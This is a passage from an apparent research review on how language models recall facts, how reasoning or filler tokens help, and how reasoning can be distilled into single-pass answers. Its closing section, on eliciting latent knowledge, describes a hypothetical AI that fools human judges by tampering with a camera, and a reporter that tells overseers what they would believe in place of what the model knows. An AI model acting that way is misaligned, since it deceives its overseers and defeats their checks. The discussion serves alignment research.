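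Placing the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores to 60% and 34%. Filler adds no sequential steps, so a strict depth limit can't have caused the failures that the filler fixed. The filler may help by giving the network more positions at which to attempt each lookup.

Another of Greenblatt's comparisons supports limited depth as the explanation. Gemini 3 Pro could add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, 89% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equaled such a sum, its accuracy fell to 36%, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 86% to 7%. A network can recall two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. Poor coverage in the training data could also produce this drop, because ordinary text rarely identifies an element by a sum. Outsiders can't change these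 models' layers or training data to test which explanation is right.

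## Why does reasoning help a model recall a single fact?

Asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 when it had to respond at once, and gave the correct year, 2018, when it could reason first. On a two-hop question, written reasoning helps because the model can write down the middle item and then look up the second fact. The Pennington question has no middle item. As Gekhman and Herzig (2026) point out in *Thinking to recall*, a model either has the year stored in its weights or it doesn't, so there seems to be nothing to work out.

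### The same model with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested how general this is. They used three models that can run with reasoning on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B), so the stored facts were the same in both conditions. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, about 90% of which need only one fact. Another 1,000 came from four EntityQuestions templates, which ask for a product's maker, a musician's label, a book's author or a person's spouse.

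They drew 100 answers per question in each mode and estimated how often at least one of k answers would be correct, for every k up to 100. Reasoning raised this rate for all three models on both sets, and the advantage often grew with k. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the rate.

Reasoning's advantage at 100 samples is surprising. If the single pass gives the right answer a probability of 2%, the model will rarely say it on the first try, but 87% of batches of 100 samples will contain it. If reasoning only raised the probability of answers like this, the two modes would score almost the same at k = 100. Reasoning still scored clearly higher, so on many questions the single pass must have given the right answer a probability of about 1% or less.

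More varied guessing could also produce an advantage at 100 samples. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* on a different set of factual questions, and found instead that models trained to reason gave the right answer more consistently when they reasoned.

The gains also don't seem to come from breaking the harder questions into parts. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helped no more on SimpleQA-Verified questions labeled as needing reasoning or several steps than on the simple ones, although there were too few of the harder questions for a precise comparison.

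### Facts that are stored but out of reach

In an earlier paper, *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found signs that models store facts they never state. They asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They compared several methods of ranking the answers. Some used only the model's output probabilities. Another used a simple classifier based on the model's internal activity as it processed a question together with a candidate answer. Each method's score was the share of right–wrong pairs in which it ranked the right answer higher.

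On average, the classifier scored 40% higher than the best of the other methods. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. This difference is called hidden knowledge. In one example, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, presumably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model never gave the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 answers, but the classifier ranked it first. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

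But recognizing an answer is easier than producing one. The classifier works on activity that already includes the right answer, which is a very strong cue. The result shows that the weights contain something about the fact, but not that the single pass came close to stating it.

Calderon and colleagues looked for the same pattern in larger models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. One question might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

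GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each test would know only 81% of the facts by this definition.

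Comparisons that apply the same standard to both sides are more convincing. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Reasoning added 11.3 percentage points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the original text and 74% when it ran in reverse, and reasoning nearly closed that gap. When the questions were multiple choice, the reverse ones were no harder than the forward ones.

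Poor training coverage predicts this result. The rare and reverse questions take no more steps than the others, but the model has had less practice at them, just as people have less practice reciting the alphabet backward than forward. Page visits are only a rough guide to how often the training text mentions a fact, so the evidence on rarity is indirect.

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. So the benefit depends heavily on whether the weights already encode the fact.

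### An empty trace

Gekhman and colleagues tested how much of the benefit depends on the trace's content by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think," repeated to the length of the original trace. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

A control tested whether the model simply performs better in reasoning mode, whatever the trace contains, by leaving the mode on but including the phrase only once. The model did consistently worse than when the phrase was repeated to full length, so length itself matters. On the Pennington question, the model gave the right year with the repeated phrase but not with the single one. Its real trace for that question had also contained nothing useful, only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search it could not run.

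With its real reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions. So for a single answer, most of the benefit comes from the empty phrase. Real reasoning does clearly better only when the model gets many attempts.

Like other filler, the repeated phrase lets the network do more in parallel but adds no sequential steps. London and Kanade (2025) prove in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that, under certain limits on numerical precision, adding enough filler enlarges the set of problems that a transformer of fixed depth can solve. In their experiments, two-layer transformers with filler learned to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones, while those without it apparently could not.

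*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what two large open models compute over filler such as dots or counting. One task was to add 93 to Mozart's age at death. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 54% to about 72%. When a question asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, the first number became readable in the network's internal activity early in the filler and the second later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In wrong answers, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

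Brauer and colleagues also copied the model's internal state at the filler positions from one question into another. This made the first question's answer much more likely, so the model does use what it computes at those positions. They describe the pattern as an ordinary single pass spread over more positions, and it looked quite different from written reasoning. Their tasks combine recall with arithmetic or other steps, so the results are only indirect evidence about recalling a single fact.

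Models have not always been able to use filler. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let’s Think Dot by Dot*, found that transformers could learn to use it in place of a chain of thought on two hard algorithmic tasks, but only with difficulty. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, but it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score without reasoning on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%.

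These results fit a function that is too limited better than they fit the other possible causes of an encoder's gap. The limit seems to be on how much the network can compute in parallel. But on SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of the empty phrase grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. This decline doesn't fit the explanation, because extra workspace shouldn't harm a network that can leave it unused. Perhaps the network performs badly on thousands of repetitions of one phrase because they are so unlike its training data.

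### Related facts as cues

Real traces on these questions seldom contain deductions. They list candidate answers, plan searches or mention related facts. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts helped, so they had a model extract the facts from each trace and remove any that only repeated the question or gave away the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, did considerably better with the remaining facts in its prompt than with meaningless text of the same length. It did better still when the facts replaced the reasoning trace, and on EntityQuestions this matched full reasoning with far fewer tokens.

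The filter kept facts that mentioned the answer in another context. A stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer reduced the benefit, so some of the benefit came from seeing the answer's name. The remaining facts still helped clearly more than the meaningless text.

In the paper's example, a model is asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered Jitari Malla. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the prompt contained the list without its tenth entry. When the prompt instead contained meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

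Gekhman and colleagues compare this to priming in human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall. The Nepal case may have a simpler explanation. Once the list reaches the ninth king, Mahendra, the model only has to recall who came after him, and ordinary text probably states that far more often than it numbers the kings. If so, the list is as much an intermediate result as a cue.

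Among the causes of an encoder's gap, missing input is the closest match for this mechanism, since adding text repairs the failure without changing the weights. The match is loose because the earlier kings, unlike a missing lab result, don't change the right answer, and the model can list them itself. The single pass lacks a context resembling the ones in which training stored the fact. That would also explain why, in the test by Calderon and colleagues, models recall some facts when given the original passage but not when given a bare question. Training on more bare questions might remove the need for such a context, so one could equally well call this a coverage problem.

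### When the recalled facts are false

The cues a model writes for itself can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in up to 100 traces per question, and excluded traces that had no facts or had facts it could not verify. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces whose facts were all true ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

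Hard questions could explain this, because they lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. So the researchers also compared traces with and without false facts on the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the success rate of the traces with false facts against the rate of those without and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no difference.

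If the lines pass near zero, false facts cut the success rate by about 15% in relative terms. The raw figures suggest cuts of 36% and 55%, so most of the raw difference would come from the questions. Even the 15% may be too high, because random error in the clean traces' success rate flattens a fitted line even if false facts had no effect. With ten traces, a question with a true rate of 50% will often show anything from 34% to 66%. The average difference within questions would be a better measure. Inserting false facts into otherwise identical traces would be a still better test, because a false fact may be a symptom of weak recall rather than a cause of the wrong answer.

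Choosing only traces whose facts were all true would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This would be an odd method to use in practice, because a system that can search the web to check those facts could search for the answer. Gekhman and colleagues instead suggest using such checks during training to reward traces with true facts.

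### Facts that no amount of reasoning can recover

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a limit on all of this. Let A be the right answer to a prompt c, and let R be the response from any procedure that only queries a fixed model, as often as it likes. Then

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; model | c)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. The response can't contain more information about the right answer than the model does, so reasoning can't supply a fact that training left no trace of. The theorem doesn't determine how much of its information a model uses in a single pass, so reasoning could still improve recall a lot.

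Their measurements on SimpleQA show both situations. Qwen3-8B scored 3.8% without reasoning and 3.3% with it, which suggests that it hadn't stored most of the facts. GPT-5 rose from 20.1% with minimal reasoning to 41.4% with more. These models were instructed to say "I don't know" if they were unsure, so a model could also gain by guessing more. GPT-5 attempted more questions, but its success rate on those it attempted also rose, from 45% to 74%. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 12.6% to 22.4% overall, while its success rate on attempted questions hardly changed (30% and 32%), so much of its gain may have come from answering more often.

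Most models gained little from reasoning beyond a modest length. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's rate of false answers rose by 25 percentage points from low to high reasoning effort, and 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had declined at low effort.

### Better recall from training alone

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) improved recall without extra tokens or cues. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to train three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions immediately. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models could not learn the test answers from them. Accuracy still rose by an average of 27% in relative terms. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46%. Prompting the original models to reason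 step by step helped less, and did not help on every test.

This gain shows that the earlier weights were worse than they needed to be, which in an encoder would count as imperfect training. A limited encoder or missing input can't explain it, because the networks stayed the same size and the questions contained nothing new. Yang and colleagues found that the original models could usually produce the newly recalled answers within 256 attempts, so the training mostly made low-probability answers more likely.

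This kind of training may not fix the same failures as reasoning. It did not consistently improve results on SimpleQA, where the original models were right only about 4–5% of the time. In the on–off comparison, reasoning kept its advantage even at 100 attempts. However, the two studies used different models, so nobody has yet compared training and reasoning on the same missed facts.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used similar training but let the model reason. They suspected that models trained to reason about mathematics had not learned to reason well when recalling facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's score by about one point on two sets of factual questions but didn't help on mathematics. After they trained it with rewards for correct answers to trivia questions, its score on new trivia questions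 rose from 60.1% to 70.0%.

This training made the traces only slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the reasoning. If reasoning helps by supplying cues, one might have expected the traces to contain better ones. When the trained model succeeded where the original had failed, it often just named the right answer sooner, which looks more like a better first guess than a better search of memory. Ma and Hewitt leave open the possibility that text can help a model recall a fact without looking like reasoning to a human reader.

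## Can training move a reasoned conclusion into a single pass?

More training on a kind of inference should close a gap caused by poor coverage in the training data, but part of the gap should remain if the network has too few layers. When a model gets a question right only after writing out its reasoning, that question and its answer can be used as an extra training example.

A network that correctly answers new questions of a given length must have enough layers for them, but if a network still fails after training, it may have too few layers or training may have settled on poor weights.

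The procedure has four steps:

1. Have the model reason at length about many questions.
2. Keep the answers, ideally only those that pass some check, and discard the reasoning.
3. Train the same network to give those answers immediately.
4. Start again with the improved network.

Repeating the procedure helps because better first guesses also improve the reasoning. Suppose a chess network judges a position as well as a two-move search does. A two-move search that uses the network to judge its final positions is then as good as a four-move search. If the network learns to match that too, the next two-move search is as good as a six-move search, though a network of fixed size can't keep improving this way indefinitely.

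### Expert iteration and amplification

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this loop expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their expert was a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations before each move. A network trained on the search's results in 400,000 positions then won 87 of 162 games against the search without doing any searching itself.

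So the gap between the network and that search had closed, but the search was not the best possible player. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, the new search won 97% of games against the old one. Doubling the old search's simulations gave it only a 56% win rate. AlphaGo Zero used much the same loop, and its network never played as well as its own search.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method for questions whose answers nobody can score, unlike a game of Hex, where the rules determine who has won. In this method, called iterated amplification or iterated distillation and amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly. As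 the model improves, the person can use its answers to build answers to harder questions.

The experiments covered five computing tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model had to work out where an item would end up after a shuffle of 64 items was repeated up to 64 times. To find its place after 40 repetitions, one can ask where it is after 20, then where an item in that place would be after another 20. The model learned to answer all five kinds of question directly, and it learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers.

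Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions must cover the subquestions as well as the questions of interest, and that the mix of the two determines how the model allocates its capacity. This is close to the coverage explanation. Their experiments used tasks that a program could split up perfectly, so they don't show that people can split up messier questions equally well.

### Chess without search

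Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did one round of this training with a separate chess engine, Stockfish 16, as the teacher. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained transformers to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, the network predicts the chance of winning after each legal move, without working through the opponent's replies, and picks the move with the highest prediction. This takes one pass per legal move, or about 30 passes in a typical position.

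The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament against other programs, it was rated 2299 and its teacher was rated 2711, so the network should take about 9% of the points in a match between them. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the engine. Only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network can't have memorized most of the answers.

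Some of the network's weaknesses come from its input and training data rather than its depth. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network has a conditioning gap because it sees only the current position and can't tell when a repetition is coming. The training data also gave every forced win the same score of 100%, so training didn't favor a win in three moves over a win in five, and the network sometimes failed to make progress in won positions. Ruoss and colleagues worked around both problems with extra rules, one of which consults Stockfish when the game is nearly won, so the ratings slightly overstate the network's own strength.

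The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Among small networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles, so extra layers made little difference. But the deeper networks had to be narrower, so this doesn't rule out a depth limit. A network can also score above 2299 without search. One from another program, Leela Chess Zero, scored 2418, although its input also includes the earlier moves of the game. With search, Leela scored 2858.

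### Distilling slow prompting methods

Researchers have also distilled slower ways of prompting a language model into direct answers. In one experiment, Llama 2 70B Chat had to join the last letters of two words, so that "Anna Kim" becomes "am". It was right 30% of the time when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rewrote the question in more detail. The researchers ran the slower method several times on each question, kept the majority answers and trained the model to give them directly, which raised its accuracy to 98%.

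The model made more than half of that gain without the slow method, reaching 69.5% when the researchers trained it on the majority vote of its own direct answers. Some of the original errors were probably misunderstandings of an unfamiliar task, which a little practice can fix.

The same approach failed on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, where the trained model's direct answers remained poor. Many of these problems need several dependent steps, so the model may have had too few layers. However, only 56.8% of the training answers were correct, which would limit the accuracy of a network of any depth.

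### Removing written steps gradually

A model working step by step writes about 70 tokens to multiply two five-digit numbers, according to *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). That paper trained a second network to predict the internal states of a model that writes out its steps, so that a student model could answer without writing them. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) used a simpler method, which first trains a model on complete solutions and then deletes a few steps at a time from the training text until only the answer is left. For 12 × 34, the text might go from "48 + 360 = 408" to "360 = 408" and finally to "408". After this worked on four- and five-digit numbers, the paper extended the tests to seven and nine digits.

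*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) investigates why gradually removing written steps works when direct training doesn't. One of its tasks is like moving a clock hand 25 times and naming its final position. Four-layer transformers trained only on the moves and the final position failed to learn the task. Those trained with every intermediate position written out learned it, and many still answered correctly after the researchers had removed all the written positions.

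A related puzzle shows what goes wrong in direct training. The input is 25 bits, and the network has to learn whether 12 particular bits contain an odd number of ones, without being told which 12. There are 5.2 million possible sets. A guess with even one wrong bit predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so training provides almost no indication that a guess is close. If the solution is written out as a running total that adds one relevant bit at a time, the network only has to find one bit per step. Each time the researchers remove a step, the network has to add just one more bit to what it already computes directly.

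Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this schedule works for a simplified one-layer transformer, in a time that grows only as a power of the number of bits. The network has a built-in function that tells odd numbers from even ones, which makes the proof somewhat easier. In an experiment with 25 bits, 12 of them relevant, an ordinary two-layer network failed when trained directly but learned the task when the researchers gave it partial totals as hints and gradually withdrew them.

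These results complicate the coverage explanation. The networks were deep enough and were trained directly on many examples of the right inference, but they still failed because training did not find suitable weights. Coverage therefore has to include how the examples present the inference. Similarly, training on composed facts helped only when the facts appeared in the right form.

The experiments provide little evidence about the limits that come from depth. A shallow circuit can track a clock hand for any number of moves, and Tsilivis and colleagues did not test the five-cup task, for which theorists expect a limit. Their networks also don't seem to have carried out one written step per layer. With the number of parameters fixed, wide networks absorbed the steps more often than deep ones, and 25-layer networks were poorly suited to a 25-step task.

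Networks had more trouble with clocks of 11 or 13 positions than with clocks of 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because 11 and 13 are prime, so a network can't split the problem into smaller ones. On a 15-position clock, it can track the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 separately, then combine them.

Removing the steps also made the networks less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers changed the mix of moves so that the totals were skewed, networks that wrote out each position did almost as well as before, but those that answered directly often failed. Accuracy on these inputs fell as more steps were removed. The networks had apparently learned shortcuts that suited the training mix.

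### Absorbing long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write much longer traces than these. Many recent methods shorten the text, but the model still runs extra passes in sequence before it answers. *INTACT* (2026) describes several of these methods, including Coconut, which feeds the network's last internal state back in as its next input.

In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to absorb whole reasoning traces, using two copies of Qwen3-4B. A frozen copy receives a problem and a reasoning trace for it, while the other copy receives only the problem and learns to predict the frozen copy's next token. The loss is the KL divergence of the trained copy's next-token distribution from the frozen copy's, in the same direction as in variational inference.

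On GSM8K, this raised accuracy without a reasoning trace from 86% to about 92%, close to the 94% the model achieved with full reasoning. But the trained model still wrote a worked solution of nearly 300 tokens, slightly longer than before training. It had become better at short reasoning but still did not do the arithmetic in a single pass.

The other task was graph coloring, in which the model has to color the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same color. The trained model gave only the solution, in about 70 tokens, and was 12% accurate, compared with 92% for the original model with reasoning. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that fully absorbing the reasoning isn't feasible for this task.

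Another of their results suggests that the training method caused the failure. When they fine-tuned the same model on the problems and solutions alone, it scored 88.7% on new graphs of the same kind, again in about 70 tokens. The model wrote no reasoning, though this is not strictly a single pass because each token can depend on the colors already chosen.

The two methods may differ because a graph has many valid colorings. Swapping red and blue throughout a solution gives another solution, and the trace determines which one the frozen copy will write. The learner doesn't receive the trace, so it can't determine which solution to match. If it starts with a different color, the frozen copy may keep steering it toward a solution that conflicts with that choice, which would be another conditioning gap.

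Fine-tuning on the solutions did not carry over to harder graphs. On two sets of graphs that need six colors instead of three or four, the fine-tuned model scored 11.4% and 26.2%, compared with 45% and 62% for the original model with reasoning. On GSM8K it scored zero because it kept generating text until it reached the token limit. A model that had learned to skip the first 70% of the trace and write the rest got the best results on the harder graphs, 80% and 89%.

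In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) proposes that reasoning is easier to absorb into a single pass in some subjects than in others. A small network learned to predict a language model's internal state at the end of its reasoning from its state near the start. On legal classification questions, a trained decoder recovered the right answer from the predicted state 63.6% of the time, about ten percentage points above the baselines. Larger models' traces were more uniform in law, but not in science or mathematics. The evidence is weak because the decoder may have learned to classify the cases itself.

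### Learning to ask informative questions

Training can improve the reasoning itself. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* compared this with training direct responses, using the game Twenty Questions. The reward for each question was its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the target. With eight equally likely animals left, a question that splits them four and four gains one bit, while a question that singles out one animal gains 0.54 bits on average.

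The researchers calculated the reward from a list of 200 animals, using GPT-5 to estimate the answer to each question for each animal. They trained one version of a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, to ask its questions directly and another to reason before asking.

The direct version got better at identifying animals, including animals that weren't targets in training. In categories absent from training, it did better than the untrained model on celebrities and countries but worse on plants. The version trained to reason solved the most games in each of the four categories. Extra computation alone can't explain this, because turning on reasoning had made the untrained model worse.

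Coverage mattered for the reasoning version too. When the list contained 100 mammals instead of 100 varied animals, the share of animal games the model solved fell from 41.3% to 16.7%, and it did worse even on mammals. Asking whether the target is a mammal gains nothing on a list of mammals, so training had taught the model not to ask a question that is very useful in the full game.

The researchers also trained a reasoning version on lists of diseases and had it question simulated patients. GPT-5 then made the diagnosis from the transcript. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin diseases that were not on the training lists, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in medical specialties the model had not trained on. Each group had fewer than 100 cases, so these gains amount to four and five more correct diagnoses.

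### How far the gains reach, and what they cost

Training has taught networks to reach some reasoned conclusions in a single pass, including strong Hex moves, most of a chess engine's judgments and the results of long chains of simple updates. The networks handled inputs they had never seen, so they had learned more than a list of answers. But the gains often shrank or disappeared when the new inputs differed in kind from the training examples, as with skewed totals and harder graphs. Success on trained kinds of question supports the coverage explanation. Each remaining failure could be due to the training data, the training method or the size of the network rather than a depth limit.

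Most of the computation goes into producing the answers the network learns from. Labeling the chess positions took the equivalent of 8,864 days of engine time on a single processor, and expert iteration spent most of its running time creating search data. Iterated amplification needed about twice as much computation per training question as ordinary training. For graph coloring, 10,000 reasoning traces of about 6,000 tokens each come to 60 million tokens. Each direct answer saves nearly 6,000 tokens, so it takes about 10,000 questions to save as many tokens as the traces used, not counting the training itself.

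Training can make up for the time it takes much sooner when the alternative is very slow. In Twenty Questions, a method that calculates information gain during play took 2,376 seconds per game, while the model trained to reason took 39. Training that model took 250 steps of about 47 seconds each, so about five games saved as much elapsed time as the training took.

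## Does a model know the conclusions that its single pass misses?

Suppose a language model correctly names Steven Spielberg as the director of *Jaws* and gives his birth year as 1946. When it has to answer immediately what year the director of *Jaws* was born, it says 1944. When it writes a sentence of reasoning first, it says 1946. Did it know the answer when it said 1944?

That depends on what counts as knowing, which researchers have to decide if they want to learn what a model knows without relying on its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces its version of the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to human judges. Some plans might swap the diamond for a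 fake or tamper with the camera. To predict that the footage will still look fine, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so it seems to know something that the judges can't see.

An obvious remedy is to add a second output, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions using the predictor's internal computation, but this training wouldn't distinguish a reporter that states what the predictor has inferred from one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Both would do equally well on simple situations, the only ones for which people can supply reliable answers. They give different answers only when the footage would fool people, and nobody can supply training answers for those cases.

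A reporter has failed only if the model knew a better answer than the one the reporter gave. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so they use a list of signs and leave the final decision to human judgment. One sign that a model knows a fact is that some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking helps the model predict well. The vault's predictor shows this sign, but the pass that outputs 1944 may contain nothing that tracks the right year.

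### Everything that follows from the stored facts

On the broadest definition, a model knows whatever follows from the facts it has stored. Standard epistemic logic uses this definition. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every world that the agent's information leaves possible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains. In every world where Spielberg directed *Jaws* and was born in 1946, the director of *Jaws* was born in 1946, so by this definition a model that has stored both facts knows the answer even while it says 1944.

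The best argument for this definition is that it distinguishes a model that has both facts from one that never learned Spielberg's birth year. Both might output 1944, but only the first can correct that answer without outside help. This difference is relevant to anyone worried about what a system might eventually work out.

But under this definition, agents know far too much, a problem philosophers call logical omniscience. Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic would know the prime factors of every number, however long, because the rules determine them. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's objection that computation makes no sense as an activity for such an agent, which would have nothing left to find out. It would also mean that a model could never learn a consequence of what it had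 already stored through extended reasoning.

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, responded by separating two kinds of belief. An agent's implicit beliefs include everything that follows from its information. Its explicit beliefs are the ones it actually holds, and they need a weaker logic. In these terms, the model believes implicitly but not explicitly that the director of *Jaws* was born in 1946. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't limit how many deductive steps an implicit belief can require.

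### Only what the model has computed

Under a much stricter definition, a model knows only the conclusions it has computed. The pass that output 1944 did not compute 1946, so the model did not know the year until it reasoned. People often talk this way about themselves. Someone who divides 1,003 by 17 and gets exactly 59 will say they have just found out that 1,003 is not prime.

A strong argument for this definition is that a conclusion can't influence what a system does if the system hasn't reached it. Suppose the vault system has stored facts about its camera that together imply a certain plan would corrupt the picture, but it has never combined them. It might still choose that plan by accident, but fooling the judges could not be its reason for choosing it.

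Taken literally, though, the strict definition rules out too much. A network that isn't running computes nothing, yet it seems right to say that it knows Spielberg's birth year, just as a sleeping person knows their own birthday. Retrieving the year takes computation too, since the question passes through dozens of layers. Once we count facts that the model would retrieve if asked, we have already allowed some computation, and it is hard to see why we should stop at exactly one pass. If we did, a network that loops its layers would know more whenever someone let it run one more loop.

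### What the model can conclude with a given amount of work

Klassen and colleagues avoid choosing between these extremes by defining an infinite series of belief levels. A sentence is in level *k* if the agent, when asked, could confirm it with at most *k* units of effort. One unit allows one step of reasoning by cases, in which the agent supposes that something is true, then that it is false, and checks whether the conclusion follows in both cases.

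For example, suppose an agent knows that Ann or Bob is home, and that if Ann or Bob is home, the alarm is off. At level 0 it can't conclude that the alarm is off, because it can rule out alternatives only by using a definite fact, and it doesn't know which of them is home. At level 1 it can suppose that Ann is home, in which case the alarm is off. If she isn't home, Bob must be, so the alarm is off either way.

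The main attraction of this approach is that it replaces an argument about the word "know" with a measurement. Researchers can report that the model fails to give 1946 without written reasoning but gives it within 20 tokens. Christiano and colleagues also set a kind of budget by requiring a model trained to report its knowledge to run in about the same time as the original.

One objection is that with a large enough budget, "knows" comes to mean only "could find out". I think researchers can answer this by always stating the budget, which distinguishes a conclusion that takes ten tokens to reach from one that takes ten million.

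The harder problem is choosing the unit of effort. In Klassen and colleagues' logic, following if-then rules from a definite fact takes no effort, however long the chain. Two-hop and ten-hop conclusions would therefore both be in level 0, although large models miss many two-hop conclusions when they answer from memory in a single pass. The level also depends on a sentence's form, so a level can contain one sentence but not another that is logically equivalent.

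Passes or written tokens are more natural units for a language model. If an agent can confirm something with at most five units of effort, it can also confirm it with at most six, so each level includes everything in the level below. But a language model can lose a right answer by reasoning for longer, as Claude Opus 4 did on the fruit-counting questions. A claim about what a model knows within a budget should therefore give the prompt and the success rate as well as the number of tokens.

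### Implied but not inferred

Amortized inference gives "implicit belief" an exact meaning, at least in an autoencoder. Christiano and colleagues describe one version of their predictor as a variational autoencoder. An encoder reads the footage before and after the actions and outputs a distribution over a hidden state z, and a decoder predicts the later footage from z. The reporter answers questions using a z sampled from the encoder's distribution.

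Suppose that, according to the model, a plan leads to tampering 10% of the time, and the picture flickers in 90% of cases with tampering and 1% of cases without it. A flicker then implies a 91% chance of tampering, but a poorly fitted encoder might still output 20%. A reporter that translated z perfectly would then report tampering only one time in five. Because the error comes from the encoder, making the reporter more honest would not help, but freezing the decoder and searching for a better distribution over z for this footage would.

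Even an exact posterior is not the same as knowledge. An autoencoder could have two prime numbers as its hidden variables, smaller first, and a decoder that multiplies them. For 1,003, the posterior puts all its probability on 17 and 59. For a product thousands of digits long, the posterior is just as definite, but no published method could find the factors in a reasonable time. It would be odd to say that a program that can only multiply knows those factors. The amortization gap can be the same size whether closing it would take ten search steps or a billion years.

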